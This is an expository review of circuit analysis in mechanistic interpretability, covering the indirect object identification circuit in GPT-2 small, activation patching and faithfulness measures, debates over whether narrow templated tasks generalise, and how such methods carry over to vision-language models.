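# Narrow templated tasks in circuit analysis, and what their image versions preserve

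## What a circuit study asks of its task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the individual parts of a neural network compute its outputs. Much of this work is circuit analysis, in which a researcher picks a task that a model can do and looks for its *circuit*, the subset of the model's components and their connections that carries out the task. The best-known circuits come from *templated tasks*, for which the researcher generates many short prompts by filling the slots of a fixed sentence frame. Studies of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, have used similar tasks involving counting, colour and spatial relations.

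Researchers disagree about how much such small tasks reveal. They choose these tasks mostly because of the technique they use to find and check a circuit.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set it out, each layer updates a token's vector by addition:

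new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds in a mixture of information from them according to those weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of many *neurons*, each of which responds to some pattern in the current vector and adds another vector in proportion to the response. All these parts read from and write to a running total called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is its prediction for the next token.

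GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers found several of the early circuits, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Circuit analysis depends on being able to replace one head's contribution, let everything downstream run as usual, and see how the logits change. This is possible because the final vector is a sum that includes each head's contribution.

### Indirect object identification

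The most closely studied circuit of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one to watch for is "John", the subject. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI).

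They built the prompts from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each template comes in two orders. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, the sentence above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Swapping the first two names gives BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". With ABBA prompts alone, a model could score perfectly by always repeating the first name. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

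Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names that have appeared so far, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They then assigned 26 attention heads, in seven classes, to this three-step procedure.

| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name onto the token just after its first mention |
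| Duplicate token | 3 | At the subject's second mention, attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
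| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when a researcher disables the name movers |

Only some of this fits the three steps neatly. The procedure does not require heads that make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. The backup heads surprised them, because disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 5%. Their account covers only attention heads. They left the MLPs running throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

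### Patching a single prompt

Such findings rely mainly on *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model, illustrated below with an IOI prompt.

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The *counterfactual input* is a matched prompt that differs in one respect, so that the correct answer changes. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the correct answer becomes "John". The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the output of every head, then runs it on the counterfactual prompt. In a third run, the model processes the counterfactual prompt again, but the researcher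 replaces the output of one head, such as head 6 of layer 8 (an S-inhibition head), with its stored output from the clean run.

The researcher reads off the *logit difference* each time: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual one, and that patching the head raises the latter to −2.1. Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch has fully restored the clean behaviour:

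effect = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual) = (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.20

One head has moved the model a fifth of the way from "John" to "Mary". Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads and averaging over a few hundred prompts shows which heads matter.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the counterfactual run into the clean one. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, as a group, with outputs from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model now favoured the subject almost as strongly as it had favoured the indirect object. By varying the counterfactual prompts, they also separated the heads' signal about which name occurred twice from their signal about where that name first occurred. The positional signal had more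 than twice the weight of the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two patching directions test different things. Patching clean activations into a counterfactual run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching counterfactual activations into a clean run tests whether the original ones were necessary. If an output requires both of two heads, restoring either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who patches only from clean to counterfactual will miss both. If either head suffices, as with a name mover and its backup, disrupting one has little effect, so patching in the other direction fails to identify them.

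Patching heads one at a time is therefore fairly crude. Zhang and Nanda tried it on IOI, using the logit difference as their measure and a cut-off of two standard deviations, and found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had used a finer variant, *path patching*, which changes what one component sends to another while holding the other heads fixed. They worked backwards from the logits, first to the heads that write the answer and then to the heads that direct those, and inspected each group by hand.

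Logits are a good unit for these measurements because every component adds a vector to the same total and so, leaving aside a rescaling step at the end, adds some amount to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that raises one logit by 2 might raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have done. Taking the difference between two names' logits also cancels whatever raises both equally, such as the parts of the model that register that some name should come next. But a patch that merely damages the model can increase the difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like an improvement.

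### Faithfulness

Patching identifies candidate components for a circuit. To test the whole circuit, researchers use *ablation*, which removes the contribution of everything outside the circuit, and measure how well the circuit still performs the task. Setting the removed activations to zero is simplest, but later layers may depend on their usual average value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each activation with its mean over prompts that contain three different names ("John and Mary … Alice"). These prompts keep the template's grammar but repeat no name, so the averages contain no information about which name to discard, or that there is one to discard.

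*Faithfulness* is the share of the model's task behaviour that the circuit preserves. The 26-head circuit had an average logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%.

Later studies mostly use a slightly different formula. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, subtract what remains when every component is ablated:

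F = (LD of circuit − LD all ablated) / (LD of full model − LD all ablated)

If the full model has a logit difference of 4.2, the circuit alone 3.4, and the fully ablated model 0.2, then F = (3.4 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.80. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model.

The subtraction hardly matters in this example, since 3.4 / 4.2 is 0.81. It can matter much more when the ablated components take their values from a matched counterfactual prompt instead of an average. A fully ablated model then produces the counterfactual prompt's answer, with a logit difference of perhaps −4.2. A circuit that still scored 3.4 would now have a faithfulness of 7.6 / 8.4, or 0.90. In practice the circuit's own score would change too. Percentages from two papers are comparable only if the papers use comparable ablations. *Case Study*,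 an unsigned online review of the IOI circuit, cites Miller and colleagues (2024) for a drop from 87% to below 50% under other ablation methods. The figure is second-hand, but a drop is plausible.

High faithfulness also does not identify a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup and negative heads, and the smaller one came closer to the full model's score (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46). They preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the model when they knocked out further heads at random or class by class. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations of heads to knock out, both circuits diverged badly from the model, the larger one by up to 3.09 in logit difference.

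### From the method to the task

Other tasks closely resemble IOI. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. The paper's circuit retains 89.5% of the full model's preference for valid years. In docstring completion, one of the tasks on which Zhang and Nanda tried out their recommendations, the model must predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, given the order of the arguments in the function's definition.

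The resemblance arises because the procedure works only on tasks of a certain kind. The answer has to be a single token, because a logit difference compares two tokens at one position, and an answer spread over several tokens has no single logit. Wang and colleagues used only names that GPT-2 stores as one token, and Mueller and colleagues checked that their names met this condition in every model they tested. The requirement also led Hanna and colleagues to exclude years that GPT-2 keeps whole. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but stores 1700 as one token, so "00" after "17" would be unnatural text for the model.

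Token positions have to line up across prompts. Patching a head's output at the ninth token requires the ninth token in the other prompt to play the same role, and a mean over many prompts makes sense only if the tokens being averaged share a role. Wang and colleagues computed their averages separately for each template because the grammatical role of a given position changes from one template to the next. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) fit all prompts for a task to one positional template and discard the rest. They describe this, along with one-word answers, as standard practice.

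The counterfactual prompt matters as much as the original, because patching can detect only what differs between the two. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" locates the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It does not locate the parts that register that the sentence is about political leaders or that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. IOI prompts allow many such pairs. Changing who gives the drink traces the identity and position of the indirect object, and putting in a third name traces the detection of the repetition. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

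Zhang and Nanda advise against adding random noise to the key word, even though doing so removes the need for a matched prompt. In a factual recall task, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in a similar word. In IOI, it disrupted a duplicate token head that works normally on real sentences. They suspect that noise takes the model outside the range of inputs it can handle. A clean word-for-word swap avoids that problem, if the task allows one.

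The model also has to be good at the task. The denominator of F is the gap between the full model's score and the fully ablated model's, so if that gap is only 0.1, a random fluctuation of 0.05 in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by 0.5. And if the model fails the task, a circuit that reproduces its behaviour is not a circuit for the task. This requirement rules out many tasks. Mueller and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on the four tasks of their benchmark, and it reached 92% on IOI but no more than 9% on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, or school science. (The 92% is lower than the 99.3% above because the model had to produce the name outright, not just prefer it to the other one.) Studies of errors, however, need a task the model sometimes fails. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong;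 the model answered 79.7% correctly in that study.

Finally, researchers need to be able to describe how the task could be done. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", and knowing that algorithm lets them identify the heads in a ranked list as name movers or duplicate detectors. They also need it for the final test of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking a proposed circuit on prompts that vary every variable in the hypothesis, so the variables have to be listed first. For IOI these are the names, their order, and which of them recurs. The variables for summarising a letter are much less clear.

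A task that meets all these requirements is valuable and tends to be reused. Mueller and colleagues included IOI because earlier work had studied it extensively, but they warned in a footnote that returning to the same tasks can lead to progress only on narrow distributions. IOI is also used to study models trained from scratch. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small transformers on IOI alone and found that a two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well as a model with several heads.

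### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

Most of this machinery carries over to VLMs, because a typical VLM contains a language model. The three that Nikankin and colleagues studied (Qwen2-7B-VL-Instruct, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B-it) share a design. An *image encoder* divides the picture into patches and converts them into a sequence of vectors. An *adapter*, which some models omit, projects these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The *language decoder*, a transformer like the one described above, takes the image vectors and the text prompt's vectors as a single sequence and generates the answer.

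A *visual token* is a vector that represents a patch of the image inside the decoder. It occupies a position in the sequence just as a word does, and the same heads and neurons operate on it. For the question "How many bananas are there?", attention heads at the question's words can attend to the visual tokens, and the model produces the answer's logits at the last position. Researchers can therefore patch or ablate a head at a visual token, or include it in a circuit. Nikankin and colleagues divide the sequence into *data positions*, which hold the image (or the list or description that replaces it in a text version of the task), *query positions*, which hold the question, and the *generation position*, which is the last token before the answer.

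A word's starting vector comes from a lookup table and is the same every time the word appears, whereas the encoder computes a visual token from the whole picture before the decoder receives it. A circuit in the decoder therefore doesn't show how the encoder processed the picture. It is also harder to change one thing in a picture and leave the rest alone than it is to replace "John" with "Mary" in a sentence.

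Nikankin and colleagues also work at a different scale, treating every attention head and every MLP neuron at every position as a separate component. That makes too many components to patch one by one, so they approximate the effect of each patch with *attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. In their version, the gradient is averaged over five inputs interpolated between the two prompts. This method scores all components at once. They then add components in order of score until the circuit's faithfulness exceeds 80%.

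Before patching a model, with text or with images, a researcher chooses which prompts to keep, what may vary between them, and which wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Heimersheim and Nanda state that a patching result holds for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it and does not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Few researchers study GPT-2 small because they are interested in the task itself, which raises the question of what such tasks tell us about the model outside them.

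## Three views on narrow tasks

Some researchers think narrow tasks are the right place to start, because experiments on them can show cause and effect. Others think narrow tasks mislead, because a component that seems to do one job on a template may do quite different jobs elsewhere. A few object to treating naming the indirect object as a single task, because a person defined that task and the model's computation may not be divided the same way.

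The disagreement is harder to follow than it should be, because the people involved use "generalise" in several senses.

### Four senses of "generalise"

Someone who claims that the IOI circuit generalises could mean any of the following:

- It carries over to other wordings. The same heads do the work when "John gave a drink to" becomes "the person John handed a drink to was".
- It carries over to other types of input. A VLM uses the same components when the two people appear in a picture.
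- Its parts carry over to other tasks. Duplicate token heads, for instance, might also help a model notice a repeated variable in a computer program.
- It carries over to other models. GPT-2 small is not the only model that works this way.

A circuit can generalise across models without generalising across wordings. If every language model learned the same shallow trick for one sentence frame, the circuit would appear in all of them but fail when the frame was reworded.

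Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability researchers want general laws but study individual cases, and that they lack principles for getting from the cases to the laws. Cognitive scientists deal with a similar problem by studying a sample of people drawn from a population. For language models, the equivalent of a person is a *model instance*, which Trott defines by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of model instances would be, so it is unclear which other models a finding about GPT-2 small applies to.

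Trott mentions in a footnote that the definition could also include particular prompts. His question about populations applies to prompts at least as well as to models. The 15 IOI templates are a sample, and the population might be every English sentence with an indirect object, only sentences in which one of two names recurs, or any text that engages those 26 heads. Much of the dispute over narrow tasks is about which of these populations a researcher may generalize to.

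Comparing circuits across models also depends on what counts as the same circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 6 of layer 8 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott lists five ways circuits in different models could correspond.

| Respect | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that meet the same definition of a job, wherever those heads are |
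| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | The heads appear at a similar point in training |
| Relation | The heads interact with other heads in the same way, for example by following heads of a certain kind one layer later |
| Configuration | The heads occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

He tried this out on a very simple component, the *1-back head*, which attends from each token to the one before it. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score is its average attention to the preceding token:

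R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(3, 2) is the share of the head's attention that goes from the third token to the second. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. Trott computed these scores on ordinary English stories, without templates. He used models from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. They came in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points.

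Strong 1-back attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve relating each model's highest score to the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all runs and sizes, though larger models developed the behaviour somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes. A claim about when 1-back heads develop would therefore generalise well across these models, unlike one about their position. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which he considers necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do.

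Within one model, positions are easy to compare because head 6 of layer 8 is the same head whatever the prompt. Researchers can measure the *overlap* between two circuits, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 heads each, with 10 in common, have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. But overlap measures only shared position, so it can be low when two sets of heads carry out the same procedure and high when the model uses one set of heads in two different ways.

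### Starting narrow

The main argument for narrow tasks is that they permit causal claims. A pair of IOI prompts can differ in a single name, whereas two paragraphs from a novel differ in hundreds of ways, and patching activations from one paragraph into the other mixes the effects of all those differences. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-inhibition heads, only the exchange of the two names' roles could explain why GPT-2 small changed its answer.

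A narrow task also lets researchers discover that an explanation is wrong. The three-step procedure for IOI predicts what the heads should attend to and how the answer should change when a given name changes. Wang and colleagues could recognise the negative and backup name movers as surprises because they had a definite procedure to compare them with. A loose account of how a model summarises a letter could have fit either kind of head without being revised.

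Shared tasks also help researchers compare methods. Zhang and Nanda could report that patching single heads had missed two of the three name movers only because an earlier study had mapped the circuit by hand. On a new task, they could not have told which heads were missing from their list. Small tasks need few resources, so more people can work on them, and a new method can show some promise before anyone invests much in it. If the method later fails on larger models, researchers can drop it.

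The most ambitious argument is that parts found on one task will recur in others. The best example is the *induction head*, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. In a passage that has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", it would raise the logit of "Dalloway" when "Mrs" appears again. Researchers had described such heads before Wang and colleagues found them in the IOI circuit. Trott points out that induction heads appear in models of various sizes, develop similarly during training, sit at similar relative depths and work with previous token heads. If many circuits consist of parts like these, each narrow task researchers solve will make the next one easier.

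Induction heads may be a favourable example, however. Trott suggests that they generalise well partly because their function concerns sequences of tokens, which are what a language model processes, and because nobody defined that function in advance using abstract human concepts. "Indirect object" is such a concept, so the success of induction heads is weaker evidence that parts researchers find by starting from a grammatical category will also generalise.

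Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, makes a more modest case for narrow work. Real networks seem to make heavy use of *superposition*, representing more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. This makes most components hard to interpret. Olah has described most circuit research as case studies that let researchers build "footholds and skills" until they know how to deal with superposition. If that is the purpose, a task only has to involve components clean enough to study with existing methods, even if it isn't typical of what the model does.

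For vision-language models, there was also a practical reason to start with narrow tasks. Nikankin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models were too weak at complex visual reasoning for its mechanisms to be worth analysing. Patching requires a model that is good at the task and access to its activations, which rules out most commercial systems. Counting and colour were reasonable choices for the models they had.

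That reason depends on the models, though, and the three in their study date from 2024 and early 2025. Open VLMs have become more capable since then, so researchers would now have to measure their weakness for each model and task instead of assuming it. Higher accuracy also removes only one of the obstacles. A question that requires several steps of visual reasoning may still have no one-token answer and no matched picture that changes just one of the steps. Many stronger models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which spreads the computation over hundreds of tokens and leaves no single position where researchers can read off the result. These obstacles could keep researchers on simple tasks long after the models can handle harder ones.

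### The streetlight objection

Critics call the preference for convenient tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because they could already see an algorithm for it, and the critics see this as a problem. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program, so a method that relies on a researcher guessing the algorithm has an advantage on IOI that it will lack on most problems of practical importance. If an advanced AI system fails in a hospital or a power station, the cause is unlikely to be a three-step procedure that someone could have written down beforehand.

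This complaint also has a statistical side. If researchers try several tasks and publish only the one with the tidiest circuit, they will make models look tidier than they are, much as a drug looks more effective when its makers publish only the successful trials. The critics would like researchers to explain how they chose the task. This seems a modest request, and it would help readers judge how surprising a clean result is.

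IOI is narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a model must complete the sentence "Alice reminded Bob that it was Charlie's birthday and Charlie wanted roller skates, so Bob gave roller skates to". The indirect object is Charlie, but the procedure Wang and colleagues proposed discards every name that occurs twice, including Bob and Charlie, so it would output "Alice". One critic tried a sentence of this kind on GPT-2 small and reported that the model correctly continued with "Charlie". One sentence is not much evidence, and the model might have simply favoured the name most closely associated with roller skates. Still, GPT-2 small must have some way of completing the sentence that the three steps do not describe. The circuit explains how the model handles a certain family of sentences, most of which happen to be solvable by removing duplicates.

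The critics also doubt that finding a subset of components that performs a task is much of an achievement. Deleting the parameters that do not help can be enough to make a network perform a task, without training the rest. A search for a small set of components with a high faithfulness score might likewise create a solution that the full model does not use. This is a serious worry for any circuit supported only by its faithfulness score, but it has less force against the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues also intervened on individual groups of heads in the full model and examined what each group attends to. The critics credit Wang and colleagues for their ablation tests. They accept that exploratory work on small problems is useful, and object mainly to how much of the field's effort it takes up.

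### Explanations that fail elsewhere

A finding can also be correct for the prompts a researcher used and still give the wrong idea of what a component does. In an online discussion in early 2023, Olah described an example from Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions. He saw interesting patterns immediately and began to form a partial explanation, but it failed when he returned to the full range of training text. The components he had identified also did other things, often as their main function.

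He added that this had been a very casual investigation, far less rigorous than the research he was criticising. The story shows that the mistake is possible, but not how often it would occur in a careful study.

Olah used proteins to illustrate the kind of explanation he wants. A biologist could describe a mixture of proteins by listing how strongly each one binds to the others, then work out from the list which protein will displace which. Or the biologist could list which proteins block which others in practice. The second list is simpler and may be just as accurate for the usual mixture, but it may fail when conditions change. A circuit derived from a single template resembles the second list. Olah's main concern is whether models will be safe in situations unlike those in which people have studied them, so he worries more about explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs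 than about general explanations with gaps.

Another participant, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shared much of this concern and applied it to IOI. They had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and thought the exact IOI format was not central to that text. Training on such text puts little pressure on a model to become good at that format in particular. The participant asked whether studying a real model on a narrow set of inputs was any better than training a small model on those inputs and interpreting that.

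Olah replied that he might even prefer the small model. In a real language model, he expects many other circuits to share components with the one under study. A template leaves most of these circuits inactive, and they become active once the researcher uses a wider range of text. A small model trained on one task has far fewer circuits that a narrow test would miss, and a researcher can examine it on everything it was trained to do. It may not closely resemble a real language model, but that limitation is at least easy to see.

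Adhikari's transformers, trained only on IOI, are models of this sort. They can do the task with two attention heads, compared with the 26 in GPT-2 small's circuit. This difference supports both sides of the exchange, because the small model is much easier to understand but would have given a poor idea of what GPT-2 small contains. The difference also suggests that many of the 26 heads are there for reasons that have little to do with IOI.

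Induction heads also sometimes do things other than induction, but Olah thinks that most of them are at least primarily induction heads, based on an informal look at their behaviour on many random pieces of text. He also distinguishes between two kinds of mistake. One is to describe a neuron's single function too specifically, for example by claiming that it detects golden retrievers when it responds to floppy ears of a certain shape, which several breeds have. The arithmetic components were a worse case, because they had several unrelated functions and the one Olah had found was often a minor one.

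This distinction is useful for judging narrow tasks. If the name movers in GPT-2 small turned out to copy place names and job titles as well, the IOI study would have found a real mechanism and given it too narrow a label. Most of what someone inferred from that label would still be right. But if the name movers mostly did something unrelated to copying, a person who disabled them to stop a model from repeating names could damage other behavior that nobody had thought to check. Researchers cannot tell from the template which of these is the case, because every prompt in it calls for a name.

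The Redwood participant still saw some value in narrow inputs. When a model behaves strangely in one narrow setting, people want to know why it does so there, so that setting is the right thing to study. The explanation will probably have to refer to how the model behaves more widely.

### Letting the circuit define the task

Both sides so far assume that a person picks a task and then looks for its circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), who also tested circuits on different templates, propose starting from the circuit and defining a task as the set of inputs that engage it. What a person regards as one task might then be several, and inputs that look unrelated might belong to the same task.

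The reasoning is that a language model learns to predict tokens, and nothing in that training requires it to use the same mechanism for every prompt that people would group under a heading like "indirect object". If it uses different mechanisms, the usual averaging over prompts can produce a circuit that describes none of them. Suppose that on half of a researcher's prompts, patching head A has an effect of 0.6 and patching head B has no effect, while on the other half the reverse is true. Each head then has an average effect of 0.3. From these averages, both heads appear to contribute on every prompt, although each prompt uses only one. Adding more prompts of the same kinds will not correct the mistake, because the researcher is still treating two mechanisms as one.

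Some researchers avoid averaging two mechanisms together by tracing the computation on one prompt at a time. But a single trace cannot show whether the model would do the same on another prompt, so the researcher still has to decide which traces to group together.

A definition based on circuits risks being circular. If a task is whatever engages the circuit, then no input can show that the circuit fails at its task, because any input on which it fails belongs, by definition, to a different task. The proposal needs a way to predict, before anyone runs the circuit, which inputs will engage it. The description "sentences in which exactly one name occurs twice" would work, because a reader can check a sentence against it. A list of inputs that have nothing in common except their effect on certain heads would be much less useful. The researcher also has to choose a cut-off for what counts as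 engaging the circuit, and a stricter cut-off could split one task into several.

People also need human-defined tasks for some purposes. A hospital that uses a VLM to count cells in an image wants to know whether it counts correctly, however the model divides up the work. Olah observes that an impartial description of a mechanism does not distinguish its correct behaviour from its bugs. To call something a bug, a researcher has to compare the model with a training distribution or with a task defined outside the model. So even if circuits turn out to be the better way to group inputs, researchers who study errors will still need the human definition.

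### What would count as evidence

The simplest test is to reword the prompts. If the model still answers correctly and the original circuit remains faithful, that would support those who start narrow, since it would show that findings from one template can hold beyond it. If the model still answers correctly but the circuit is no longer faithful, that would give the critics some support. Circuit failures that follow a recognisable feature, such as the order of the names, would suggest that the researcher had merged two tasks, as Wu and colleagues would expect. Scattered failures would count against their view too, because no better way to group the prompts would be apparent. If the model itself does badly on the reworded prompts, the test provides little evidence about the circuit.

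Comparing a text task with its image version tests whether components recur across types of input. A high overlap between the two circuits would suggest that they do but, for the reasons given above, would not prove it. Swapping components between the two versions while preserving the model's performance would be stronger evidence. The swap could work even when the overlap is low, which would show that different heads do the same job.

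Photographs can test Olah's worry. If the components that represent "left of" in pictures of coloured shapes do the same in photographs, his experience with arithmetic is not a good guide to this case. His worry would be justified if they mostly do other things once the scene contains shadows, overlapping objects and a background. But they could also fail in photographs for a less interesting reason, if the image encoder passes on poorer information about a cluttered scene.

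The strongest evidence that a mechanism found through counting or colour tasks also supports wider visual reasoning would come from intervening on it and correctly predicting the effect on a harder task. A correlation between models' scores on the two tasks would be much weaker evidence, because better models tend to do better on both. If such interventions affect only the original task, counting and colour may be roughly like the IOI format for GPT-2, in that the model can do the task but rarely needs to.

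If the streetlight objection is right, tasks on which a model behaves cleanly should have smaller or simpler circuits than other tasks. To test this, researchers need to look for circuits in tasks they would normally reject, and publish even messy results. If the rejected tasks have circuits as compact as those of the popular tasks, selecting for clean behaviour has done less harm than the critics fear.

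## Does a circuit found with one wording hold for another?

The easiest way to test a circuit is to reword the prompts used to find it. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, mostly on small text models. One team found that GPT-2 small uses all 26 heads of the IOI circuit on sentences that the circuit was not meant to explain. Another found that different templates for a single task can have circuits with almost nothing in common. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams changed their prompts in different ways, and one emphasised heads while the other counted the connections between components.

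### Sentences the three-step procedure should get wrong

If the model discards every name that occurs twice, it should fail on sentences that repeat both names, since no name is left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and made two variants with the same answer. DoubleIO inserts "Mary was happy" before John's second mention. TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice.

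They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared the full model with the original circuit, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

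The full model gets worse as Mary's name is repeated, but on average it still prefers the right answer. A logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit barely gets worse, and on TripleIO it scores more than twice as high as the full model. It therefore fails as an explanation of the model, because it should reproduce the model's difficulties as well as its successes.

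Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high scores to the way researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, only John's second mention has a path through the duplicate token heads to the end of the prompt. The test fixes all other paths at their averages, including the one from Mary's second mention. This ablation in effect supplies the answer, because the duplicate token heads then receive information about only one repetition, always that of the wrong answer, and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it. In the full model, one S-inhibition head, head 6 of layer 8, attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends to John more than twice as much as to Mary. Ordinary IOI prompts cannot reveal this problem because they repeat only one name.

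To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues reran the path patching search on each variant. They found the same 26 heads in the same roles. The DoubleIO circuit keeps all 110 connections of the original circuit and adds 10, which carry information about the repetition of Mary's name. TripleIO needs another 10. These additions make the circuit worse at the task, lowering its logit difference on DoubleIO from 2.72 to 1.62, but bring it closer to the full model, with a faithfulness of 0.77.

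So the model uses the same heads on these sentences, but the three-step description no longer applies. If the S-inhibition heads receive signals about both repetitions, something else has to favour one name. Nainani and colleagues partly explain this with a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first in the prompt. The model and the DoubleIO circuit both do better when Mary comes first. How the model resolves the rest of the conflict is still unknown.

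This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the IOI heads beyond the original prompts. It is weaker evidence about rewording in general, because the variants keep the original sentence and add a short one in the middle. They don't show whether the circuit holds for a different grammatical construction.

### Templates that divide into groups

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) varied the templates more widely. They studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. In the agreement task, the model should follow a singular noun with a singular verb and a plural noun with a plural verb. The data for this task has 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version.

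For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from a mixture of templates and found a separate circuit for every prompt. They described a circuit by its *edges*, the connections along which one component's output reaches another, and scored it by its *unfaithfulness*:

U = |1 − F|

Unfaithfulness is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness, F, and 1, so a circuit with F = 0.85 or F = 1.15 has an unfaithfulness of 0.15. The researchers kept enough edges to bring the average unfaithfulness below 0.2, then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits.

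For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits from templates in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Random error does not explain this well, because it would also have reduced the overlap within groups.

The templates suggest a possible reason for the split. In "The teacher from the parents", the next verb has to agree with "teacher", so the model must carry that noun's number past several later words. In "The teachers that the parent", the next verb has to agree with "parent", which is already the last word, so no attention head has to move its number. Both are subject-verb agreement, but if the two groups differ in this way, it is less surprising that their circuits differ, because only the longer-distance cases require moving the number.

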